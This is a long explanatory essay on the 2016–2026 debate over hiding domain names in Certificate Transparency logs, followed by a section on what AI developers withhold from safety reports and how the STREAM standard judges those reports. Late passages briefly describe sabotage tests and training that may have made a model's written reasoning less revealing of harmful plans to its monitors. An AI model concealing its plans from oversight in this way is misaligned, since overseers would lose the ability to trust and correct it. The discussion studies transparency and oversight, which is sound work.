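Device makers had their own reasons for wanting redaction, which Mozilla lists with responses. A maker might put a device's identity number or location in its certificate to help manage a large fleet, and an attacker would then be able to use a public log to find where the device was and how to reach it. Customers would control the device through a browser, so it still needed a certificate that ordinary browsers accept. A maker forced to use a private CA might write custom software instead and never update it. The November 2017 discussion that Stradling joined on the CA/Browser Forum's mailing list included another case, from the car industry, which might want to control some parts of vehicles remotely.

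According to Mozilla, Chrome held that such devices should not use public CAs at all. Devices that nobody updates had already delayed the retirement of SHA-1, an older hash function, and of short keys. This is a good reason to keep out a camera whose software will never change. It is a weaker reason to keep out devices that update regularly over the network, as some makers said theirs did. Mozilla answered the fear of attacks on cameras by asking why anyone would knock a random camera offline, which misses the makers' concern about botnets.

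Companies could also switch off the logging requirement for chosen domains on computers they managed. An edit to the list by Mozilla records that some enterprise customers called this unworkable because they had hundreds of domains that changed frequently. The editor doubted that these customers were trying to hide the layout of an internal network, reasoning that surely no company has hundreds of constantly changing internal domains. The setting suited a company that issued laptops to its staff, but did not help with Bowen's example of employees who used their own phones.

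### What a monitor can make of a question mark

The main argument against redaction was that monitors couldn't tell which subdomain a redacted certificate covered. Suppose the owner of example.com gets certificates for www from a single CA and asks a monitor to report any from another CA. A contractor runs cdn.example.com and a marketing agency runs demo.example.com, each using whichever CA it likes. The log then shows a certificate for `?.example.com` from a CA the owner has never used. Either company may have ordered a routine certificate, or an attacker may have obtained one for www. The monitor can't tell which happened, so it has to raise an alarm.

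To clear the alarm, the owner must prove to an unfamiliar CA that it controls the domain, obtain the full certificate and tell the monitor to ignore the entry. Sleevi did not think monitoring could work at scale if owners had to do this repeatedly. Hashed labels, which Rob Stradling raised again, would have let the owner test the entry against "www", but strangers could have run the same test.

Klieman answered that most such alarms would be useful. If the company had a rule about how much to hide, an unexpected `?.example.com` would mean that somebody had broken it, and the company would want to know. That works when one team orders all the certificates, but less well when an outside contractor who has never seen the rule orders one. Nick Lamb described a case inside a single company, where Bob is allowed to get certificates for two test servers and Alice is responsible for www. Bob's team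 obtains a "test" certificate for www, which the log shows as `?.example.com`, and Alice hears about it only when someone from Bob's team shows it off at a conference.

Klieman also maintained that redaction affected only the organisation that chose it. Sleevi's counterexample was a person who buys example.com from its previous owner. The buyer had no part in the decision to redact but inherits the risk, because a series of `?.example.com` entries in the log doesn't show whether the seller still holds a valid certificate for www. If the entries read `?.internal.example.com`, the buyer could at least avoid that branch and put its own servers under corp.example.com.

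Redaction would also make it harder for outsiders to report suspicious certificates. Sleevi noted that a researcher who sees an odd certificate for www.example.com can warn the owner, but has little reason to do so after seeing only `?.example.com`. According to Mozilla's summary, supporters of redaction pointed out that every other field would stay visible, so monitors could still catch nearly all breaches of the issuing rules. Opponents rightly replied that redaction would hide invalid names. Monitors had caught several CAs accepting names that contained spaces or forbidden characters. Even so, "nearly all" seems a fair estimate, and losing the ability to catch these faults was a much smaller loss than losing the names themselves.

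The remaining worry was that people would redact names unnecessarily. Klieman's plan made full logging the default, but Sleevi imagined a CA that technically complied while its order page steered customers towards redaction. Mill expected the pressure to come from customers. In his experience of government, IT departments would turn off the disclosure of names as soon as they learned they could, and never think about it again. He knew of only one federal agency that was aware of Censys, a service that scans the internet for certificates, and that agency had opted out. A single agency is weak evidence, but Symantec soon provided more.

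### Getting a hidden name back

On 26 April Sleevi wrote that the Chrome team had not found a way to balance these interests. The obstacle was "recourse", meaning what a domain owner can do when redaction goes wrong. A CA might hide a label without permission, a new owner might inherit redacted certificates, or a security team might find that someone elsewhere in the organisation had ordered one. In each case the owner needs to learn the full domain name in the certificate.

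Bowen had noticed earlier that the CA/Browser Forum's Baseline Requirements, the minimum rules for CAs, did not oblige a CA to help. He proposed that anyone who could show control of a domain should be able to get copies of its certificates and have them revoked. Sleevi doubted that this would be enough. The CA might have lost its records or gone out of business, or it might refuse. A browser maker can only really threaten to stop trusting a CA, which would not deter one that had already closed.

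Attackers could also use a right to see hidden names. Someone who took over a web page on the domain for an hour might pass the CA's check and request every hidden name, which would reveal the layout of the company's network. Sleevi gave another example, with no break-in. Foo Corp, which uses example.net, buys Bar Corp, which uses example.com. Foo moves Bar's servers to example.net under their old labels, so internal.corp.example.com becomes internal.corp.example.net, and eventually lets example.com lapse. Whoever registers example.com next can request the old certificates and learn the layout of Foo's current network.

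Mozilla records a partial answer from supporters of redaction. Each CA would run a public process for such requests, and the original applicant could object. But if the certificate is fraudulent, the original applicant is the attacker, who could block the owner's request. Without a right to object, the process is open to the abuses Sleevi described. Supporters also argued that redaction had not created the problem, since an owner who finds an unfamiliar certificate with the full name visible also needs help. That is true, but that owner already knows which server is at risk and can begin to protect it.

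Tom Ritter replied to Sleevi on the same day with a design that did not depend on the CA's cooperation, borrowing much of it from an earlier message by Adam Langley. It would work roughly like this:

1. The domain owner publishes a public key in the DNS, along with its permission to redact.
2. The CA encrypts the hidden label and a random number with that key, and puts the result in the precertificate.
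3. The CA also adds a hash of the label and the random number together.
4. The owner finds the entry in the log, decrypts the label with its private key and checks it against the hash.

The hash is meant to expose a CA that encrypts a false label. The final certificate contains the random number and the same hash, so a browser can check that the real name matches the log entry. The owner can read the name even if the CA has closed or refuses to answer. An attacker who controls a web page for an hour cannot read the name without the owner's private key.

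Ritter acknowledged that the design was complex and that people lose keys. It also relied on DNSSEC, which uses signatures to protect DNS records from tampering, and he thought adopting DNSSEC throughout a domain was a lot to ask of a company just for redaction. Langley had already noted that someone who takes over a domain would not have the previous owner's key. The design would therefore have helped an owner whose CA or contractor hid a name without permission, but not the buyer in Sleevi's example. Still, it came closer to solving the problem of recourse than anything else in the discussion.

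### The decision of May 2016

On 24 May, Sleevi (2016) announced in *Name Redaction* that Chrome would not accept redacted certificates. The CT standard then in force did not provide for them. Domain names also cannot contain question marks, so a CA that put `?.example.com` in a log that Chrome trusted would be promising to break the rules, and Chrome would treat the entry as misissuance.

The working group's next version of the standard did describe redaction at that point, but Chrome was unlikely to accept it there either unless someone addressed the concerns about recourse. Sleevi wrote that this was not "a rejection of redaction outright" and that the team could reconsider it if a solution balanced the interests of domain owners, the public and the wider system.

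Richard Salz, who had defended private names in the discussion, replied that the conclusion had seemed "pre-ordained" from the start. Sleevi thought this too cynical and asked whether Salz had ideas for addressing the concerns. Salz confirmed that he supported redaction but declined to say more because he was afraid of hurting colleagues he hoped to keep working with.

The record gives only limited support to Salz's complaint. Sleevi at first leaned towards the two-label compromise and soon came to prefer Ayer's opt-in, and Laurie, another Google employee, wanted owners to decide. These positions suggest that Google had not already settled on a refusal. The complaint is better supported if Salz meant that the contest was uneven. The Chrome team framed the question and judged the answers. Sleevi had also said on 5 April that the team would lean towards less redaction until someone found a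 suitable policy, so opponents needed only one unsolved problem to prevail. The hardest problem, recourse, came up less than a month before the decision.

### Symantec's redacted certificates in use

Symantec offered redaction anyway. By default it logged full names, but a customer could choose to show only the registrable domain. It sent the redacted precertificates to a separate log called Deneb, which Modi said would let customers monitor their domains without giving up their privacy. Chrome did not trust Deneb, so it did not count receipts from that log.

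At first outsiders could not check Deneb properly either. A monitor needs a log's public key to verify the log's signed statements, and on 7 June Graham Edgecombe asked where to find Deneb's. Three days later Modi pointed to a support page, but Stradling found only a hash of the key there. Symantec had added the key itself by 17 June.

On 3 June Ayer pointed to a redacted entry from Deneb that had turned up in two logs that Chrome trusted. Logs do not record who submits a precertificate, so anyone could download an entry from Deneb and submit it elsewhere, as Bowen had done several times with his own CA's certificates. Under the policy of 24 May, the copies looked like misissuance by Symantec. Modi replied that the company could not control what other people did with the entries.

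Sleevi conceded that the announcement had been ambiguous and suggested ways to keep such entries in one place. Deneb could overwrite the CA's signature with random data so that other logs would reject the entry, but this would also destroy the proof that the CA had approved it. Alternatively, Symantec could preserve the proof by signing redacted precertificates with a separate key that no other log accepted. Bowen proposed a new type of document with a valid signature that no software could process as a certificate.

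Chrome 53 was the first version to enforce the rule for Symantec. Sleevi's change, *Require Certificate Transparency for Symantec-operated roots*, made Chrome show a full-page error when a new Symantec certificate did not meet its logging policy. A week after the release, Ayer reported in *Why Chrome 53 is Rejecting Chase Bank's Symantec Certificate* that visitors to choosemyreward.chase.com were getting the error. The site was open to the public, so there was no reason to redact its name. United Airlines had made the same mistake but replaced its certificates before most users received the new version. The logs also contained redacted certificates for Amazon, FedEx, Goldman Sachs, Mitsubishi and Siemens sites that Ayer thought were probably public.

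Some failures that autumn were unrelated to redaction. According to *ssl issues with chromium* (2016), copies of Chrome more than ten weeks old stopped relying on their built-in list of logs and rejected properly logged Symantec certificates with the same error code.

Ayer partly blamed Symantec's instructions for the Chase error. The instructions recommended full names for public websites and described the other option as meant only for private domains. Further down, they warned that browsers "may" display a warning, when Chrome was certain to. *Symantec claim* (Stradling, 2016) quotes an earlier email, from May, in which Symantec told customers that Google was requiring "all SSL/TLS certificates" to be logged from 1 June. For ordinary certificates, the requirement actually covered only Symantec and one other CA. Modi replied that the email was meant for Symantec's own customers and that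 the company had not intended to confuse anyone.

Symantec's service had both of the features that Klieman had offered as safeguards, full logging by default and a choice for the customer, but public sites still ended up with redacted certificates. This supports Mill's prediction that organisations would hide names whether or not they needed to, but not Sleevi's suspicion that CAs would push customers into it, at least in Symantec's case. Ayer, who also runs a business that sells log monitoring, named a handful of companies and gave no total for Symantec's customers, so it is unclear how common the mistake was. Clearer instructions might have prevented some of the errors, and the DNS opt-in might have prevented more, since customers would have had to add a CAA record deliberately.

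People noticed the Chase mistake only because Chrome refused the certificate. If Chrome had accepted redaction, choosemyreward.chase.com would have loaded normally, the log would still have shown `?.chase.com`, and the bank would have had no reason to recheck the option it had chosen.

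## Mandatory logging since 2018 and what public names cost

In October 2016, five months after Google refused redaction, its Chrome team announced that Chrome would distrust any public website certificate issued from October 2017 onwards unless it met Chrome's logging policy. Sleevi invited people to tell the IETF working group within three months about any needs that CT did not meet. Peter Bowen took this to mean that customers had to explain why they wanted a name hidden, and that Chrome would consider technical solutions only if it accepted the reason. He had already sent the group some examples and reported that they had prompted little discussion.

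In April 2017, Sleevi announced in *Certificate Transparency in Chrome* (2017) that the deadline would move to April 2018 to give other browsers time to protect their own users and companies time to get better tools for managing certificates. Sleevi did not give redaction as a reason. Entrust, a CA, wrote in *Certificate Transparency Deadline Moved to April 2018* (2017) that the policy discussions were still far from a conclusion and that other browsers had not settled their rules.

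Google kept to the second deadline. In *Certificate Transparency Enforcement in Google Chrome*, O'Brien (2018) told CAs that Chrome would show a full-page warning for any public certificate issued after 30 April 2018 that did not comply. Chrome 68 began enforcing the rule on 24 July, according to the US government notice *Chrome Certificate Transparency Requirements*, which warned that visitors to federal intranet sites with unlogged certificates would get connection errors.

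Few sites broke, according to *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?* by Stark, Sleevi and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google. The paper used data that Chrome collects from its users. In the week ending 2 September 2018, the rule applied to 42.6% of encrypted connections, and 99.5% of those complied. The ten sites that caused the most errors had no receipts, and eight of them belonged to governments. Users who saw the warning clicked through it 49% of the time, compared with 28% for certificate warnings in general. Two months earlier, before the general rule took effect, eight of the ten worst sites had failed because of Symantec's redaction option, nearly two years after Ayer reported the error at Chase.

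Among other browser makers, Apple had announced by late 2018 that it would require logging for certificates issued after October of that year. Microsoft supported CT but had not announced plans to enforce it. Mozilla had written code to check receipts in Firefox but left it switched off, and Stark and colleagues report that a performance problem had delayed it for more than a year. Kondracki, So and Nikiforakis reported in *Uninvited Guests* in 2022 that Apple's Safari and the Opera browser enforced logging but Firefox did not. Firefox began requiring receipts on desktop computers with version 135, in February 2025.

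RFC 9162, which the IETF published in December 2021 as the successor to the original CT specification, contains neither hidden labels nor the restricted intermediate. Keeping them would probably have made little difference to Chrome. In 2016 Sleevi told CAs to assume that Chrome's policy would keep using the original specification, and said the team did not feel obliged to support restricted intermediates even if the new specification described them. A wildcard was the only remaining way to hide a label in a logged certificate.

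### Three ways to stay out of the logs

A company that could not use a wildcard still had three options in 2018. The most thorough was a private CA, which the company could run itself or pay a public CA to run. *Change to Chrome's CT policy* (DeBlasio, 2026) confirmed that Chrome applies its logging rule only to certificates that trace back to its built-in list of CAs, so certificates from a private CA need no receipts. However, as Entrust pointed out in November 2016, the company has to install the private CA's root certificate on every device that will connect. That is feasible for office laptops but not for customers' phones. The company also has to guard the CA's key, because anyone who stole it could impersonate other websites to those devices.

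Alternatively, a company could buy a public certificate, ask the CA not to log it, and set its own copies of Chrome to accept it. For the 2018 deadline, O'Brien announced that administrators would be able to exempt a CA that issued certificates only to their organisation, instead of listing every address. The settings would cover employees who signed in to Chrome with a managed account on their own devices, which partly met Bowen's objection. They did not cover outside visitors, or employees who used another browser that checked receipts.

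The simplest option was to leave the certificate unlogged and accept the warnings. AWS (2018), Amazon's cloud-computing business, let customers switch off logging for individual certificates. Its examples included newproduct.example.com, which would reveal an unreleased product, and payments.example.com, which would show an attacker what the server did. AWS acknowledged that Chrome would show errors but thought this "may be preferable to exposing the information". The option suited servers contacted only by other programs that did not check receipts.

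Unlogged certificates also weakened monitoring. If a CA left certificates out of the logs on request, an impostor who got past its checks could make the same request, and the domain owner's monitor would not find the impostor's certificate. Chrome would still reject it, but software that did not check receipts would accept it.

### How the opt-out ended in 2026

Under the 2018 rule, CAs could still issue unlogged certificates, but Chrome would reject them. Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026), dated 5 February, requires every CA on Chrome's list to log each precertificate before issuing the corresponding certificate, starting on 15 June 2026. Until that date, the policy only recommended logging, within 24 hours. If a CA breaks the policy, Chrome can remove it from the list and would then stop trusting its certificates by default.

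In April, DigiCert (2026) told customers that it would remove its opt-out from logging on 1 June, two weeks before the deadline, and would log even test certificates. It said some customers had used the opt-out for branding, privacy or network security, and advised them to use private certificates instead. For communication between organisations, it offered certificates under X9, a separate set of rules that browser makers do not control. The change did not affect certificates already kept out of the logs. DigiCert said that most customers already logged everything but gave no figures.

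DigiCert's current guide, *Logging all public trust TLS/SSL certificates to CT logs*, says Chrome's policy requires CAs to log both precertificates and final certificates. The policy requires logging only for precertificates and recommends it for final certificates. The difference doesn't matter to most companies that want to hide a name, because the precertificate already contains the name. Under the policy's wording, a CA that issued a certificate without first making a precertificate would be ignoring only a recommendation, but DigiCert does not offer its customers this option.

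Amazon's certificate service stopped letting customers opt out of logging on the same day as DigiCert. AWS's *Document history* gives upcoming browser policy changes as the reason. On 29 July AWS added advice not to put confidential information in the domain names of public certificates. A customer planning newproduct.example.com now has to choose a less revealing name, use a wildcard or move to a private CA.

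The new policy also required CAs to state in their own policy documents, by 15 June, that they follow it. Let's Encrypt announced in *2026.08.10 CPS missing root program attestation* (2026) that it had missed the date and had filed a preliminary incident report. The report was required because Chrome's policy treats any failure to meet its terms as an incident that the CA must disclose publicly.

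The enterprise setting no longer keeps a newly issued public certificate secret, because the CA has to log it even if the company's browsers would accept it unlogged. Companies can still hide hostnames by using private CAs, which are exempt from logging, or wildcard certificates. Lehle, Sattler and Zirngibl found in *Structure and Origin of CT Based Domain Lists* that 18% of the names in a list drawn from the logs were wildcards, although companies also use wildcards for convenience.

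### What strangers can learn from the names

Supporters of redaction had predicted that public names would reveal private information and help attackers find targets. In 2016 Entrust warned that full logging would give an attacker a "blue print" of an organisation's secure servers.

Roberts and Levin (2019), in *When Certificate Transparency Is Too Transparent*, tested the prediction about private information. They took the certificates that Censys had collected from logs and internet scans by May 2019 and searched the domain names for common American surnames and first names. Some websites gave each user a subdomain with its own certificate, which in effect published their membership lists. Seven such sites exposed more than 130,000 usernames. An IBM database service put customers' email addresses into its server names, replacing the punctuation with hyphens, which revealed 5,861 addresses.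 Roberts and Levin also identified more than 4,000 customers of a Microsoft security service.

They found a product leak of the kind AWS had described. The media company Discovery obtained a certificate with "samsungtv" in the name on 25 October 2017, eight months before it released its app for Samsung televisions. Chrome's general rule was not yet in force, so it did not cause this leak.

The study measured what anyone could have read and did not look for cases of misuse. Some of the exposure was avoidable, because a site that gives each user a subdomain can cover all the subdomains with one wildcard certificate. Hiding each name behind a commitment would also have protected most of the examples, but the dates of the entries would still have shown how fast a site was growing. The arguments of 2016 had centred on companies' servers, but many of the names Roberts and Levin found belonged to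 websites' users, who had not chosen how the sites obtained certificates.

Logged names also help strangers find names that are not in the logs. Scheitle, Gasser and colleagues (2018), in *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem*, counted the labels in certificates logged by 26 April 2018. They combined the common labels with known registrable domains to make 210.7 million new names, then queried the DNS to see which existed. Some domains return an answer for any name, so the researchers repeated each query with a random label as a control. The guessed names received 80.3 million replies and the random ones 61.5 million, which left 18.8 million newly discovered names. A large public database of domain names listed only 1.1 million of them. A company could not have protected itself from this method by redacting its own names, because the guesses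 came from patterns in everyone's certificates.

### How quickly bots arrive

Scheitle and colleagues also tested whether anyone was using the logs to find targets. They obtained certificates for eleven random subdomains that they had disclosed nowhere else. The first DNS queries arrived between 73 seconds and about three minutes after the names entered the logs, and nine of the eleven subdomains received a web connection within about two hours. One machine, in a network known for ignoring abuse complaints, tried 30 ports, the numbered channels through which a computer offers its services. The test shows that strangers watch the logs, but eleven names are too few to estimate how many of them are hostile.

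Kondracki and colleagues ran a much larger experiment over ten weeks from November 2021. They obtained 4,657 certificates for three kinds of name. Some names contained well-known brands, such as paypal-reviews, and others suggested software that attackers often look for, such as wp-admin. The rest used fruits, vegetables and colours for comparison. Each name also began with a random label so that bots could not find it by guessing.

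The names received 1.5 million web requests from 31,898 internet addresses. On average, the first request came 5.9 minutes after a certificate was created, and the fastest came after 12 seconds. Most addresses visited only names that contained brands, and Kondracki and colleagues suspect that many belonged to companies looking for phishing sites. They sorted the bots into 539 campaigns by the files they requested, and 105 campaigns included at least one malicious request. The malicious requests came from 272 addresses, less than 1% of the total. Decoy services for remote control or file transfer also received login attempts from 675 addresses.

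During the experiment, researchers disclosed a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. This allowed a comparison between bots that read the logs and bots that scan the whole internet, and in this case the scanning bots reached the decoy servers first. The servers received 2,188 requests that tried to exploit or test for the flaw. Of these, 1,502 went to the servers' numerical addresses, came from 181 sources and began on 10 December 2021. The other 686 went to names from the logs, began two days later and came from only three sources, two of which belonged to organisations that fight abuse.

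The experiment probably understates the danger to a real site, because the decoys displayed only a short notice about the study. Kondracki and colleagues expected that a full WordPress site would have drawn more attacks. The experiment also could not measure how much a list of internal server names would help someone planning to break into a particular company, which was closer to what Entrust feared.

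Attackers have used the logs to compromise real sites. In *Root Causes 223* (2022), a podcast from the CA Sectigo, the hosts described attackers who watched for new WordPress sites and installed malware before the owners had secured them. Redaction would have helped only some of these owners, because the log would still have shown the registrable domain, and a bot can try that domain with or without www. Kondracki and colleagues offer a more reliable remedy, securing the server before requesting the certificate.

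### What full names helped to catch

Full names also make fraud easier to find. Scheitle and colleagues searched the logs for names that imitated Apple, PayPal, Microsoft, Google and eBay, excluding the companies' own domains, and found more than 126,000 likely phishing names. One was `appleid.apple.com-7etr6eti.gq`, which a hurried reader takes for apple.com, although the registrable domain is com-7etr6eti.gq. If a CA had logged it as `?.?.com-7etr6eti.gq`, a search for "apple" would have missed it. The two-label compromise of 2016 would have kept "apple" visible.

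Other imitations, such as www-hotmail-login.live, were in the registrable domain, which would have remained visible under any of the serious proposals. Scheitle and colleagues do not say how many of the 126,000 were of each type, so the number that redaction would have hidden is uncertain. It would probably have grown, since fraudsters would have had an obvious reason to ask for redacted certificates.

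Full names also helped the researchers diagnose a CA's mistake. They found a certificate from the Hungarian CA NetLock whose receipt did not match its contents. The logged precertificate should have matched the certificate, but it had entirely different domain names and even a different issuer. NetLock revoked the certificate and issued a new one but did not explain the cause. Twelve GlobalSign certificates also had invalid receipts, but only because the CA's software had put the names in a different order. NetLock's invalid receipt would have revealed a fault even if the log had hidden some labels, but full names made it easy to tell that serious fault from GlobalSign's harmless one.

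### Merits and market power

Google's arguments for refusing redaction in Chrome don't explain why the rest of the industry had to accept it. Scheitle and colleagues point to Google's position "controlling a large portion of the browser market". The timing supports their explanation. The five largest CAs, which issued 99% of certificates in April 2018, greatly increased their logging as Chrome's deadline approached, with the sharpest rises from March. Stark and colleagues, including Sleevi, acknowledge that a few major players drove the rollout and that it might have failed if only smaller ones had backed it.

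Some companies logged certificates voluntarily. Stark and colleagues examined the 10,000 most popular websites in early 2018 and found that Cloudflare had obtained the certificates for 42.4% of the sites that met Chrome's policy. Cloudflare logged all its certificates, although no browser required this for most of them. Let's Encrypt had rejected redaction for its own certificates before Google announced its decision. These choices are evidence that logging had benefits besides avoiding rejection by Chrome, although only Let's Encrypt's choice concerned redaction.

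Refusing redaction was reasonable on the merits. Supporters of redaction never found a workable way for a domain owner to recover a hidden name, and the later studies found extensive leaks but little evidence of serious damage. Chrome's market power made the decision final, because a public certificate that fails in a browser with over two billion installations is hard to sell. Chrome's team judged which reasons for secrecy were good enough, and a CA that disagreed could not appeal to anyone else.

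Google's influence also extends beyond Chrome, because other applications use Chrome's list of trusted logs to check receipts. In *Upcoming changes for 3p applications relying on Chrome's CT Log Lists*, DeBlasio (2026) warned that Google would change the list from July in ways designed to break these applications temporarily, so that their developers would notice that further changes were coming.

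The merits of the 2026 rule are less clear. Chrome had already rejected new unlogged certificates for almost eight years, so its users gained little direct protection. The main beneficiaries are people whose software does not check receipts, and domain owners, whose monitors can now expect to see every new certificate from a CA that follows the rule. The customers who lost the opt-out had accepted Chrome's warnings in exchange for secrecy and, like the companies that chose wildcards, largely bore the risk themselves. An impostor who opts out of logging for someone else's domain puts other people at risk, which is the best argument for the new rule. DigiCert cited Chrome's policy and the general aim of greater transparency and security to its customers, but did not make this argument.

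## What AI developers withhold, their reasons and what the law allows

The server names that AWS let customers keep out of the logs could have helped an attacker or a competitor. AI developers withhold parts of their safety records for the same two reasons. They argue that a detail would help somebody do harm (a hazard claim) or would help a rival (a secrecy claim).

Anthropic (2025) gave two reasons for redacting parts of a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, which assessed the risk that the model would contribute to a catastrophe by acting against its developer's intentions. Some of the redacted text "would directly increase risks related to misuse", and some would have revealed commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". Anthropic mentions public benefit only for the commercial redactions, so by its own test it should reveal a trade secret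 when the public benefit is large enough. Anthropic weighed that benefit itself, but it gave the full text to an internal review team and to METR, an outside evaluation organisation, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 policy on severe risks, is less specific. It allows OpenAI to redact or summarise published results "where necessary, such as to protect intellectual property or safety". "Such as" allows for other reasons, and a summary, unlike a redaction, need not show that anything is missing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which followed in May 2026, explains how the company complies with newer laws. Its section on model reporting commits OpenAI to including details of risk assessments in system cards and adds no grounds for withholding them. OpenAI (2026) said the older policy was still the foundation of its approach.

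The evidence about Google DeepMind is what it left out of its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared that report and two others with a reporting standard called STREAM.

### What STREAM asks developers to report

Developers test whether a new model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, and they publish results in system cards, also called model reports. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting one kind of test, the benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

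- the threat that the test relates to
- how the evaluators built and graded the test
- how they got the model to perform at its best
- the model's scores
- a comparison, usually with human experts
- what the developer concluded

A reviewer awards one point, half a point or nothing for each criterion. The points measure only the reporting, so a developer can earn full marks by clearly describing a bad test.

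STREAM lets a developer leave sensitive details out of its public report without losing points if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and that body vouches for them in a statement. The developer does lose points if it only says the details are sensitive.

Reed and colleagues applied the criteria to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out between April and June 2025. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were met only in part, and seven were not met by any. Counting partial matches, the Gemini report met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria for any one test, the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23, and the o3 report met 11 of 20 for one of its tests. These were among the most detailed reports of their time, and some other companies had published nothing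 on their leading models. All three predate STREAM, so the developers could not have followed it, and later reports may be better.

No report gave a sample question, a full account of how the evaluators drew out the model's abilities, or a concrete description of the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may have withheld some of this information because it was hazardous or commercially valuable, but allow that they may not have thought to include it.

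### Test questions and laboratory protocols

A question in a biological weapons test can contain dangerous information, and a good answer can be more dangerous because it may be a usable laboratory protocol. McCaslin and colleagues count as hazardous any detailed account of how to obtain such a weapon or complete a critical step in an attack, as well as little-known details about particular pathogens. The main concern is someone who wants to do harm but lacks the expertise. The claim that disclosure is hazardous is very strong here because a laboratory method keeps working, whereas a software flaw loses most of its danger once users install the fix.

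The secrecy claim is weaker. Outside firms such as Deloitte wrote some of the questions, and a rival that copied them might save some time and money. Contamination is a separate and better reason for developers to withhold the questions, since a later model could score well by remembering published answers.

But readers can't tell what a test measures if they can't see any of its questions. Anthropic's report on Opus 4 described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, including "specific steps of the weaponization pathway". Reed and colleagues could not tell whether the questions required the model to retrieve facts or to reason and plan, which matters because a model that can plan a complicated project is more worrying than one that can only retrieve facts.

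A developer can usually show what a question is like without publishing its dangerous parts. McCaslin and colleagues wrote a sample question that asks for a laboratory protocol involving a pathogen. They blacked out the pathogen's name and every technical step, but left the structure of the question, the approximate length of each missing passage and a note that the question was of about average difficulty for the test. OpenAI had published a similar, partly redacted question in 2024. Publishing one sample question also carries much less risk of contamination than publishing the whole test. The hazard claim therefore justifies withholding nearly all the questions and answers, but it doesn't explain why the three reports of 2025 included no sample question.

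### Ways of drawing out a model's abilities

A test shows only what the evaluators managed to get out of the model. Elicitation means trying to get the model's best performance, for example by rewording the prompts, giving it software tools, letting it try several times or allowing it more computing time per answer. Evaluators may also use a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, and OpenAI's policy calls for one that almost never refuses on safety grounds.

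Suppose a model scores 40% with a plain prompt and 65% with better tools. A reader who sees only the 40% can't know that a determined user could get much more out of the model. McCaslin and colleagues cite criticism of developers that reported results only for models with safeguards on. Such results make a model look less dangerous than it would be once somebody bypassed the safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged in its pilot report that it was not highly confident in its elicitation for three tests of Opus 4's ability to carry out sabotage.

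Both claims are strong for elicitation, because a malicious user could copy the prompts and tools to get more dangerous help, and a rival could use them to improve its own product. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers publish as much as they can and show the rest to an independent party, which would check that the elicitation followed good practice and say so publicly. A developer could safely publish many details, such as whether refusals were off, how many attempts the model had and how much computing time it used, because these don't reveal the prompts.

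### Scores, sample sizes and thresholds

A malicious user might learn from a score which model to ask, but not how to make a weapon. Rivals also gain little from it. All three developers published scores, but the information readers need to interpret them was incomplete.

The Gemini report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, although the experts took a harder version of one test. The experts' scores were already public, so neither hazard nor secrecy can justify leaving out this comparison. Haste is a more likely explanation, because developers often conduct and review these tests under intense time pressure, as McCaslin and colleagues observe.

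OpenAI's report on o3 shows how much a test's format can affect its results. On a virology test in which the model had to pick the one correct answer, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, so a reader could easily have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1. The test's designers later recommended a harder format in which the model has to find every correct answer, and on that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. This was hardly concealment, since OpenAI had stated which format it used and the designers had not yet published their recommendation.

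The number of questions in a test is harmless to publish and has almost no commercial value, yet it affects how far anyone should trust a score. If a model answers half of 33 questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 17 percentage points either way. With 330 questions, it is about 5 points. Readers who don't know the number can't tell whether a difference between two models' scores is real or due to chance.

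A threshold is the score at which a developer would start to worry. In an example by McCaslin and colleagues, a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, is strong evidence that a model lacks expert laboratory skills. If the score is higher, the developer should test further. The developer registers this rule with an outsider before running the test. Otherwise it could see a score of 63% and then decide that only 70% would have been worrying.

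A threshold seems hard to misuse, except by a developer who tunes a model to score just below it. Reed and colleagues found that OpenAI set thresholds in advance but kept them internal, while Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests without explaining how it would combine the results into a verdict. Reed and colleagues accept that a developer may prefer to judge the evidence as a whole because the science is young. Even then, the developer could publish an indicative set of results that would change its mind, and revise that set later if necessary.

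### Compute, unreleased models and research methods

Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, explains that US law defines trade secrets broadly. Information qualifies if a company treats it as secret and it is valuable because competitors don't have it. Model designs, training data and the amount of computing power used can qualify, as can the knowledge that an approach failed.

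Knowing how much computing power a developer used to train a model would help a rival estimate the developer's costs and plan its own spending, but would be of little use to a criminal. Legislators use this figure to decide which models a law covers, so without it outsiders can't check whether a developer is right to consider a model exempt. For that purpose, the developer could disclose only whether the figure was above or below the legal threshold.

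Hattingh notes that the fact that an unreleased model has achieved some capability can itself be a trade secret. A rival that learns something is possible will spend money on it with more confidence. Disclosure may also create a security risk, because a thief would know what to steal. However, a developer's own staff may use a powerful model for months before release, and the public can't prepare for risks from a system it hasn't heard of. In its policy, OpenAI promises to publish information about "major deployments", although its internal testing rules also cover some systems that only its staff use.

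Decisions about withholding are hardest for research methods, because the same fact can be valuable to a rival and essential to a safety argument. Part of Anthropic's safety argument for Opus 4 was that the company could read the model's written reasoning and would probably notice a plan to cause harm. Anthropic disclosed publicly that its training had put some pressure on that reasoning, which probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information there. It gave METR further details but left them out of the public report. Those details could teach a rival about Anthropic's training process, but readers also need them to judge how far to trust the written reasoning. Disclosing the problem and the direction in which it might bias the evidence was still much more useful to readers than a blank passage, and it probably did the company little harm.

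### California's rule on redaction

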